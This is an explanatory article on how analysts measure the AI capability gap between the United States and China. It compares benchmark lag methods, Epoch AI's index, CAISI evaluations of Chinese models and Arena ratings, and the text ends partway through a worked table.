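# Measuring the gap in AI capability between the United States and China

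## What is being compared, and which gap matters

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, investors and researchers have tried to measure the gap between the two countries, and their estimates range from near parity to an American lead of a year or more. The estimates differ partly because the methods differ and partly because "capability" can refer to the best model a country has, the chips in its data centers, the share of its businesses that use AI, or the weapons its army has in service. Which country leads depends on which of these is measured.

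The comparison centers on large general-purpose models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date.

### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also have models near the top of the rankings. These companies mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

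Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) covers most of the developers described here. DeepSeek, a startup, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model and previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

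Rankings change within weeks. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of selected benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score models). By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in late October. That put it above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

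### How a model is trained, tested, released and run

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of numerical parameters and a large store of text, code and images. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of the data. The developer then trains the model on worked examples and on tasks where success earns a reward. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided largely among 896 "expert" subnetworks. It uses 16 of these at a time, which saves a great deal of computation.

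Testing involves choices that a table of scores doesn't show. For its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI tested some rival models itself and copied other scores from public leaderboards. It used three different harnesses, the software through which a model handles files and tools, and three of the benchmarks were its own. Moonshot still placed K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which makes the table more credible than most companies' launch material.

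Developers can release a model in steps. Moonshot first offered K3 through its app and an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It charged $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $15 per million of output. Eleven days later it published the weights, a download of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone may download them, but few can run the model, for which Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more AI chips. Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore still pay somebody else to run it.

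The steps matter for measurement because they happen on different dates. Moonshot was already using an early version of K3 for engineering work before the public had seen the model, so comparing release dates can give a different result from comparing what each company had internally.

### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goals are to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and be the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing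 Items* (2022) gives military uses as a main reason. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it described as "on par with OpenAI-o1", then a leading American reasoning model, and the news shook stock markets around the world. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Independent testers ranked it close behind the best American models. Until that summer, many Western analysts had believed Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). By early November, Moonshot had also published the weights of K3.1 Pro, TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

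### Inputs, outputs and effects

Most measures of national AI strength fall into one of three groups. Inputs are the chips, electricity, researchers and money that go into making AI. Outputs are what developers produce, chiefly models and scientific papers. Effects are what those outputs lead to, such as use, revenue, productivity and military power. The 2017 plan mixes the last two, calling for world-leading theories and technologies, which are outputs, and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which is an effect.

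A country can lead in one group and trail in another because an advantage in one only loosely translates into an advantage in the next. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alibaba's plan amounts to less than a quarter as much per year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Yet Chan put the Chinese lag in models at only "several months or more". He attributes this partly to scarcity, which pushed Chinese engineers to use resources more efficiently. They activate only a fraction of a model's parameters at a time and store the parameters in less precise number formats, which makes the model cheaper to run. Some also use distillation,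 which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Smuggled chips and computing power in other countries also help.

The two countries also lead in different inputs. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers warn of a shortage of power for their data centers. This difference takes years to affect models, if it ever does, because Chinese developers are for now limited more by chips than by power.

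The link between outputs and effects is even weaker. The United States has most of the best models, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the national security publication The Cipher Brief, ranked it 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent. Singapore was at 61 percent. Open weights weaken the link further, because a model made in Hangzhou can raise productivity in Ohio. Effects also feed back into inputs, because revenue from customers pays for the next round of chips. American companies earn far more revenue directly from their models than Chinese companies do, so a Chinese lead in downloads does not bring a matching budget for chips.

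JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "enablers" and "indicators" of AI leadership and scores both countries on seven dimensions. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful lead, but one that is narrower and more fragile than commonly believed. But the scores are the authors' qualitative judgments, and a reader who cared about only one dimension could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

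### What a lead is for

Which gap matters depends on what the lead is meant to achieve. According to JPMorganChase, Washington is betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting that wide adoption and the integration of AI into physical industry will count for more. Four purposes recur in the debate, and each needs its own measure.

One goal is to be first to build AI that speeds up AI research. If a model can do much of the work of designing its successor, the leader's next model arrives sooner, and a lead of a few months could widen. In JPMorganChase's account, the Biden administration held a version of this view. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was possible, and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first. This tipped its policy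 toward denying China chips. The measures that matter most for this goal are the best model inside each company, released or not, and the computing power available to run it and test its ideas. Adoption figures matter little. Chan concedes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and a race to AGI, but he argues that Chinese policymakers are not mainly running that race. Chinese companies do already use AI to speed up some of their AI research. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

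But being first may not be decisive. The leader has to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one before the follower catches up, and Chinese developers have so far followed within months despite having far less compute. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND have proposed a "rideout" strategy, in which the United States would prepare to withstand the transition to AGI whether or not it gets there first. China's record of following quickly supports their proposal, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the research, so it cannot show whether a follower could keep up once AI did most of it.

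Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, military advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. On this view, a three-month lead in models means little, because armed forces take years to absorb a technology. The relevant measures are the number of systems in service, the time from prototype to trusted use, and whether systems work without a network connection, since an enemy will try to cut it. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, so they can't be built into weapons or field equipment. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that put speed of adoption first, but Estes thinks the main obstacle is the work of cleaning data, establishing clear authority and integrating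 AI with old systems.

Cyber operations are a hard case for Estes's argument. Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase warns that such a model could widen the difference between two countries' capabilities "overnight". An intelligence agency can use one to break into a network without first retraining an army. A lead of a few months at the frontier may therefore matter a great deal, and a count of fielded drones would miss it. The gap is also hard to measure in practice, because neither military publishes the figures that the absorption view requires and China runs models that outsiders have never tested.

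For economic growth, the relevant measure is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, drawing on earlier industrial revolutions, is the best-known advocate of judging the contest this way. Beijing's "AI Plus" program, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government, rests on much the same idea. But a technology can be widely used without raising growth. JPMorganChase found that the productivity gains that would justify America's AI investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. A survey that counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a factory that reorganized its production around AI is a poor measure of output. And if the most valuable work needs the most capable models, a country that spreads weaker ones widely could have high adoption but gain less from it. Adoption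 rates are therefore more useful alongside data on how intensively people use AI and for what.

The last purpose is influence abroad, and the question is whose models other people build on. Chan argues that this matters and that Washington should consider financial incentives for American open-weight models. He notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. Whether this amounts to influence is less clear. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba money or data, and it can switch to a better model when one appears. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone modify and sell it. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, an earlier model, added only one condition to the usual terms, which was that products with more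 than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Leverage is easier to see where a foreign customer also rents its computing from Huawei, Alibaba or Tencent, all of which are expanding their AI services overseas, so cloud contracts are a useful check on download counts.

### Which country a model or company belongs to

All of these measures depend on deciding what counts as American and what counts as Chinese. That is simple for Moonshot, a Beijing company with Chinese investors, but it was not for Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. The startup behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).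 Marina Zhang (2026) called the move an "identity reconstruction", meant to present the firm as having no nationality. Meta bought the company that December for $2 billion.

On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to reverse its purchase of Manus. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) describes the order as an attempt to stop technology and talent developed in China from passing to an American company. By August the sale had been cancelled and Manus was preparing to operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). An analyst who sorted companies by headquarters and owner would have listed Manus under China in early 2025, Singapore by that autumn, the United States at the start of 2026 and Singapore again by autumn 2026.

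Beijing applied another rule, based on where the technology and the people came from. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, said in AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’* that China wanted to set a precedent for entrepreneurs who might take sensitive know-how abroad without approval. "Singapore-washing" is the press's name for moving a Chinese company's legal home to Singapore while the substance of the business stays in China (Asia Times, 2026). Manus went further and closed its Chinese offices, but Beijing still claimed it. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) raises the possibility that other founders may still try the same route. Beijing's rule may be more useful for a military comparison, because there it matters which government can compel a company to cooperate.

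Chips and people raise the same problem on a larger scale. Counting the chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese developers rent in other countries, while counting chips by owner credits the rented ones to the companies that own them rather than the developers using them. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The figure suggests a deep pool of talent, but its implications for the balance between the two countries depend on how many of those researchers work for American employers.

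Models can also combine American and Chinese work. When an American startup adapts Qwen to its own product, the resulting model belongs to an American company, but most of its parameters come from a Chinese one. Distillation can likewise bring American work into Chinese models. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of training on Claude's outputs at large scale. If a Chinese model gets some of its ability this way, its score partly reflects American research, and its developer's next advance may depend on continued access to American models. Chan regards these distillation campaigns as serious but thinks they explain only part of Chinese progress, since Chinese developers also publish methods that American researchers recognize as real innovations.

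## How a lag in months is calculated from test results

Analysts often express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, because a 12-point lead may mean far more on one test than on another. They find when American models first scored what Chinese models score now, which makes results from different tests comparable. The lag depends heavily on which tests they use and how they match one model to another. Published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, support a lag of either two months or eight.

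### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, 4.3 months later, DeepSeek released R1, which reached several score levels that o1-preview had been the first to reach. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level, and it was 4.3 months on the day R1 came out. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In September 2024 it was also 4.3 months, although nobody could have known that at the time.

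On any given day the two lags usually differ. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had released o1, a stronger model than o1-preview. The research group Epoch AI scores o1 at about 143 on its index of model capability. In its comparison of the two countries, R1 scores 139, DeepSeek's May 2025 update scores 142 and Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3 scores 145. Chinese developers therefore needed up to six months after R1's release to reach the level OpenAI already had that day, and analysts could not measure this lag until they did.

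The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, while the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower will move in the future. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's current level about 7 months ago. If the follower gains only 7 points a year, it will need almost 14 months to reach the leader's current level. A government that wants to know how long its lead will last needs the forward-looking figure, but it can calculate only the backward-looking one now.

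If an analyst dates each lag to the leader's release, the most recent months will include only the levels that followers matched quickly, because the harder ones are still unmatched. The lag will then seem to be shrinking even if it isn't. Dating each lag to the follower's release avoids this problem, so today's figure can be fairly compared with older ones.

### Timing when models cross a threshold

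The simplest method uses no statistical model. An analyst takes one benchmark and marks score levels on it, usually every 5 percentage points. For each level, the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so is one data point. If the same two models are the first to reach several levels, the analyst counts them only once.

In the spring of 2026, a group of analysts used this method on 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 data points. They drew one smoothed curve for the nine benchmarks with public questions and another for the eight with private questions. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both curves, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

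The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models prepare for public tests more than their American rivals do. Some may fail to filter the questions out of their training data (contamination), and some may tune a model to do well on a particular test. Another possible reason is that the public and private benchmarks cover different subjects. All three reasoning benchmarks, where open-weight models trailed most, were private. Some of the private tests have also leaked in a way that favors closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and running the ARC-AGI puzzles on closed models exposes the questions to the companies that host them. If this helped closed models cross levels early, the estimated lag of 8 to 10 months is too long.

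The lag this method records can also be longer than the time a given model is behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about 10 months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the model was less than 10 months behind. The data point came from a level that a closed model had reached 10 months earlier and that no tested open-weight model had reached before Kimi K2.5. When a developer rarely releases models, or its models are rarely tested, a new model will cross several old levels at once and add some long lags to the average.

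Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the analysts had to decide whether an untested model would probably have crossed a level first. They gave most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected. They published the data and the reasons, so anyone can check the decisions, but another group could reasonably have made different ones.

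### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, its scores can no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, old and new, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* of the ECI gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The index uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for school and university exams. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so it can compare students who sat different exams.

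The calculation starts from a table of models and their benchmark scores, with many cells empty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A slope, α, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The benchmarks must have some models in common, but not all. If a 2023 model and a 2025 model never took the same test, 2024 models that took both models' tests can connect them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out this approach and also uses it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

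The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To find a lag, an analyst looks up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. By this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

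Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models are shorter. It put their average lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. These figures are consistent with the seven-month average because they cover a different group of models and a later period. The seven-month average covers three years, including 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, so it is a poor measure of the lag at the end of those three years.

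A lag of this kind is sensitive to small differences in score, as two Chinese models from April 2026 show. In the table that accompanies the four-month estimate, Epoch AI gives GLM-5.1, released on April 7, a score of 149.9. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on August 7, 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. Kimi K2.6, released 13 days after GLM-5.1, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models shortened the lag by three months, but it is well within the margin of error. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, which is above GPT-5.5's.

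Those intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-founded estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

Large jumps between releases also tend to shorten the measured lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap of early 2026 equals about seven months, not four. The difference arises partly because no closed model between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 151.6, so the leader's date for that level is later than a smooth trend would give. Measuring the lag on the day a new Chinese model comes out shortens it further, because the follower has just made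 its own jump. The four-month estimate is therefore probably too low.

A model's score on the index can also change as new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.6 points in one of Epoch AI's tables and 146.5 in a later one. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but in the 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart. The gap's rise from 7 points to 8 is therefore not evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slight widening when it compares the lags in months.

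### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It runs the tests itself and fits a simpler version of IRT to the results. In CAISI (2026), its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. There is no slope, so the formula treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI fitted it to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to each of five domains and, within a domain, to each benchmark.

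V4 was tested on nine of the benchmarks. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, were held-out, meaning their questions are not public. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
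| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Math | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Math | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Math | 97% | 92% | 100% |
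| Capability score | All | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 scored 800, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best models of each country, and the lines were also roughly eight months apart.

Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good as V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 14 gives V4 odds of about 0.28 to 1, or a success rate of 22 percent. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, V4 would still succeed about 88 percent of the time, which is why the two models look almost equal on the math benchmarks.

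V4 did not fall as far behind as 22 percent against 80 on any of the nine benchmarks. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models almost always solve with tasks that neither can, which brings their averages closer together. A single capability score also fits V4 rather badly. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three math tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The overall score depends on how these results are weighted. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of V4's nine tests in its domain, so it counts for as much as the three math tests together. An analyst who gave most of the weight to science and math would have found a much shorter lag.

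DeepSeek's own choice of tests led to a shorter lag. On the results in its technical report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference came mainly from benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out, including CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well. Contamination cannot explain the whole difference, because CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, is public. V4 also seems weaker at long tasks with tools, which older question-and-answer tests don't measure.

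CAISI found V4 cheap for its ability. The closest American model in price and performance was GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Two months later, in July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI did not convert this into a lag, but the two models were released about six months apart. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

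At least some of the apparent fall in the Chinese lag, from eight months to six, may come from CAISI dropping ARC-AGI-2, a test on which V4 had done badly. Without it, the July results cover four domains instead of five, and they add a benchmark in which models write exploits for Google's Chrome browser. On seven of the eight benchmarks given to both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, by 39 percent to 32.

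CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, gave no lag in months. CAISI called the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on one math test, slightly above GPT-5's 92, but only 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 74. V4's results were uneven in the same way five months later.

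The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated the lag on cyber skills, and found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6.

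### Where the estimates can go wrong

Luck affects any method that looks for the first model to reach a level. Scores vary a little from run to run, and the first model over a threshold is more likely than others to have had a good run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If a benchmark includes results for more closed models than open-weight ones, the closed models have more chances to cross the threshold early by luck, which makes the lag look longer. IRT reduces the problem by pooling many tasks but doesn't remove it, because CAISI draws its trend lines through record-setting models, and a model can set a record by luck.

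CAISI fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models from o1 onward and shows the range of lines consistent with the data. This helps with uneven release dates, because a single launch affects a trend line less than it affects a comparison of two models. However, the method assumes that progress is steady, which would be wrong if one country had recently sped up.

Testers with private questions often avoid a Chinese developer's own service, since using it would mean sending the developer the questions. Instead, they rent the open-weight model from another company. Some of these companies make small, hard-to-detect errors in how they run the models, which lower the scores. This would make Chinese models look worse especially on private benchmarks, and could explain some of the difference between private and public results. CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights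 and running the models on servers it rented, with the developers' recommended settings. It then reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for errors. For the math tests, it used Z.ai's own prompt, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

CAISI's reliance on PortBench is harder to defend. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description. Giving every model the same token budget is also debatable, because a model that needs more tokens but costs less per token might do better under an equal budget in dollars.

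CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls against China. Its 2025 announcement on DeepSeek put CAISI's findings of "shortcomings and risks" in the headline. When it tested GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is reasonable for measuring maximum ability, but customers don't get those versions. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4's results, and it reported V4's low cost. The threshold study, which had no government backing, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, so political bias isn't needed to explain CAISI's estimate of eight months.

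Finally, several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The substitution works fairly well for recent years. When the threshold analysts left out all open-weight models except Chinese ones, the results hardly changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably longer. The substitution also assumes that China's closed models are not much better than its open ones, which was true in April 2026. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview at 150.2, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day. The substitution would fail if an American company released the best open-weight model or if leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

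### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newer estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind, as of September 2026, on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly to measure reasoning. In October it put them 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range from the summer, but it is only weak evidence that the lag grew, because the two organizations used different tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models, but it covered only cyber skills and gave no lag in months.

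The American frontier moved a long way in the same period. On October 23, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on the ECI, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 8 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 equal the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Fable 5.2's release did not change any Chinese model's backward-looking lag, because the date when an American model first reached that Chinese model's level stayed the same. But it lengthened the forward-looking lag, since Chinese developers now have further to go. At the frontier's recent pace, 8 points would take them about seven months.

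The leading model can also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate indices for the two subjects. Astra scored 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. A Chinese model therefore has to match a different American model in each subject, and its lag may be much longer in one than in the other.

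## Why leaderboards and different tests disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The two covered much the same models but measured the gap differently. The Stanford researchers looked mainly at how many points separated the best models on a ranking of users' preferences, while Epoch AI looked at which country reached each level first and how long the other took to follow. A country can be only a few points behind and still reach each level months later.

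### What 39 Arena points mean

Stanford's evidence comes from Arena, a website where people type in a question and get answers from two anonymous models. They vote for the answer they prefer, and Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players. On a chess-style scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's rating minus B's.

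In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, voters would choose Claude's answer over Dola-Seed's about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point lead corresponds to about 85 percent of votes, so Chinese models have narrowed the gap considerably.

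Stanford HAI expressed the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 percent, but that percentage means very little because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. Only the differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6 percent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would rise to 8.4 percent, though the votes would be the same. The percentage also depends on which score is used as the divisor. The report gives Claude's 49-point lead over GLM-5, then the best open-weight model, as both 3.3 percent (dividing by the higher score) and 3.4 percent (dividing by the lower).

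The report's own data also give little support to the claim that the countries traded places. In those data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 in February 2025, five points behind OpenAI's o1. A five-point lead corresponds to 50.7 percent of votes, so this can fairly be called a tie, and R1 may have been ahead for a time before more votes came in. By March 2026 the United States clearly led, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI each having a model rated above the best Chinese one. Epoch AI also puts the United States ahead.

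Arena ratings also depend on what users ask. When both models answer an everyday question correctly, people vote on tone and layout. Stanford's researchers used ratings that adjust for style, which removes some of this effect but doesn't make the questions harder. Two models can therefore be almost level on Arena and far apart on a programming task that takes a day. Developers can also prepare their models for Arena. Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis the Stanford report cites, warned that companies may privately test several variants of a model, and showed that training on more Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. American and Chinese companies can both do this, so it is hard to say which country it favors.

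### Why gaps in points shrink near the top of a scale

Most other leaderboards use scores that cannot go above 100. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that such scores must eventually converge, no matter how much more one competitor spends than another.

They define P(C) as the performance a developer gets from an amount of training compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C grows. Two developers start with the same amount, C₀. Each year, one multiplies its effective compute, which includes improvements in hardware and algorithms, by a, and the other multiplies it by a larger number, b. The metric is "meek" if

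P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every b > a > 1 and every C₀. In other words, the difference in performance disappears even though the ratio between the two developers' compute grows without limit. If the difference persists, the metric is "mighty". Their theorem is that any metric with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores rise toward the same ceiling and never fall, so they must end up arbitrarily close together. An unbounded metric with regular growth is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

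The theorem describes the very long run, but a simple example shows the same effect within two years. Suppose a model's score is σ(x), the logistic curve from the previous section, where x is the model's capability relative to the difficulty of the test, measured in logits. The leading country is always 1.5 logits ahead, and both countries gain about 3 logits a year, so the follower stays about six months behind.

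| Stage of the test | Leader's x | Follower's x | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and very hard | −2.3 | −3.8 | 9% | 2% | 7 | 6 months |
| One year later | 0.75 | −0.75 | 68% | 32% | 36 | 6 months |
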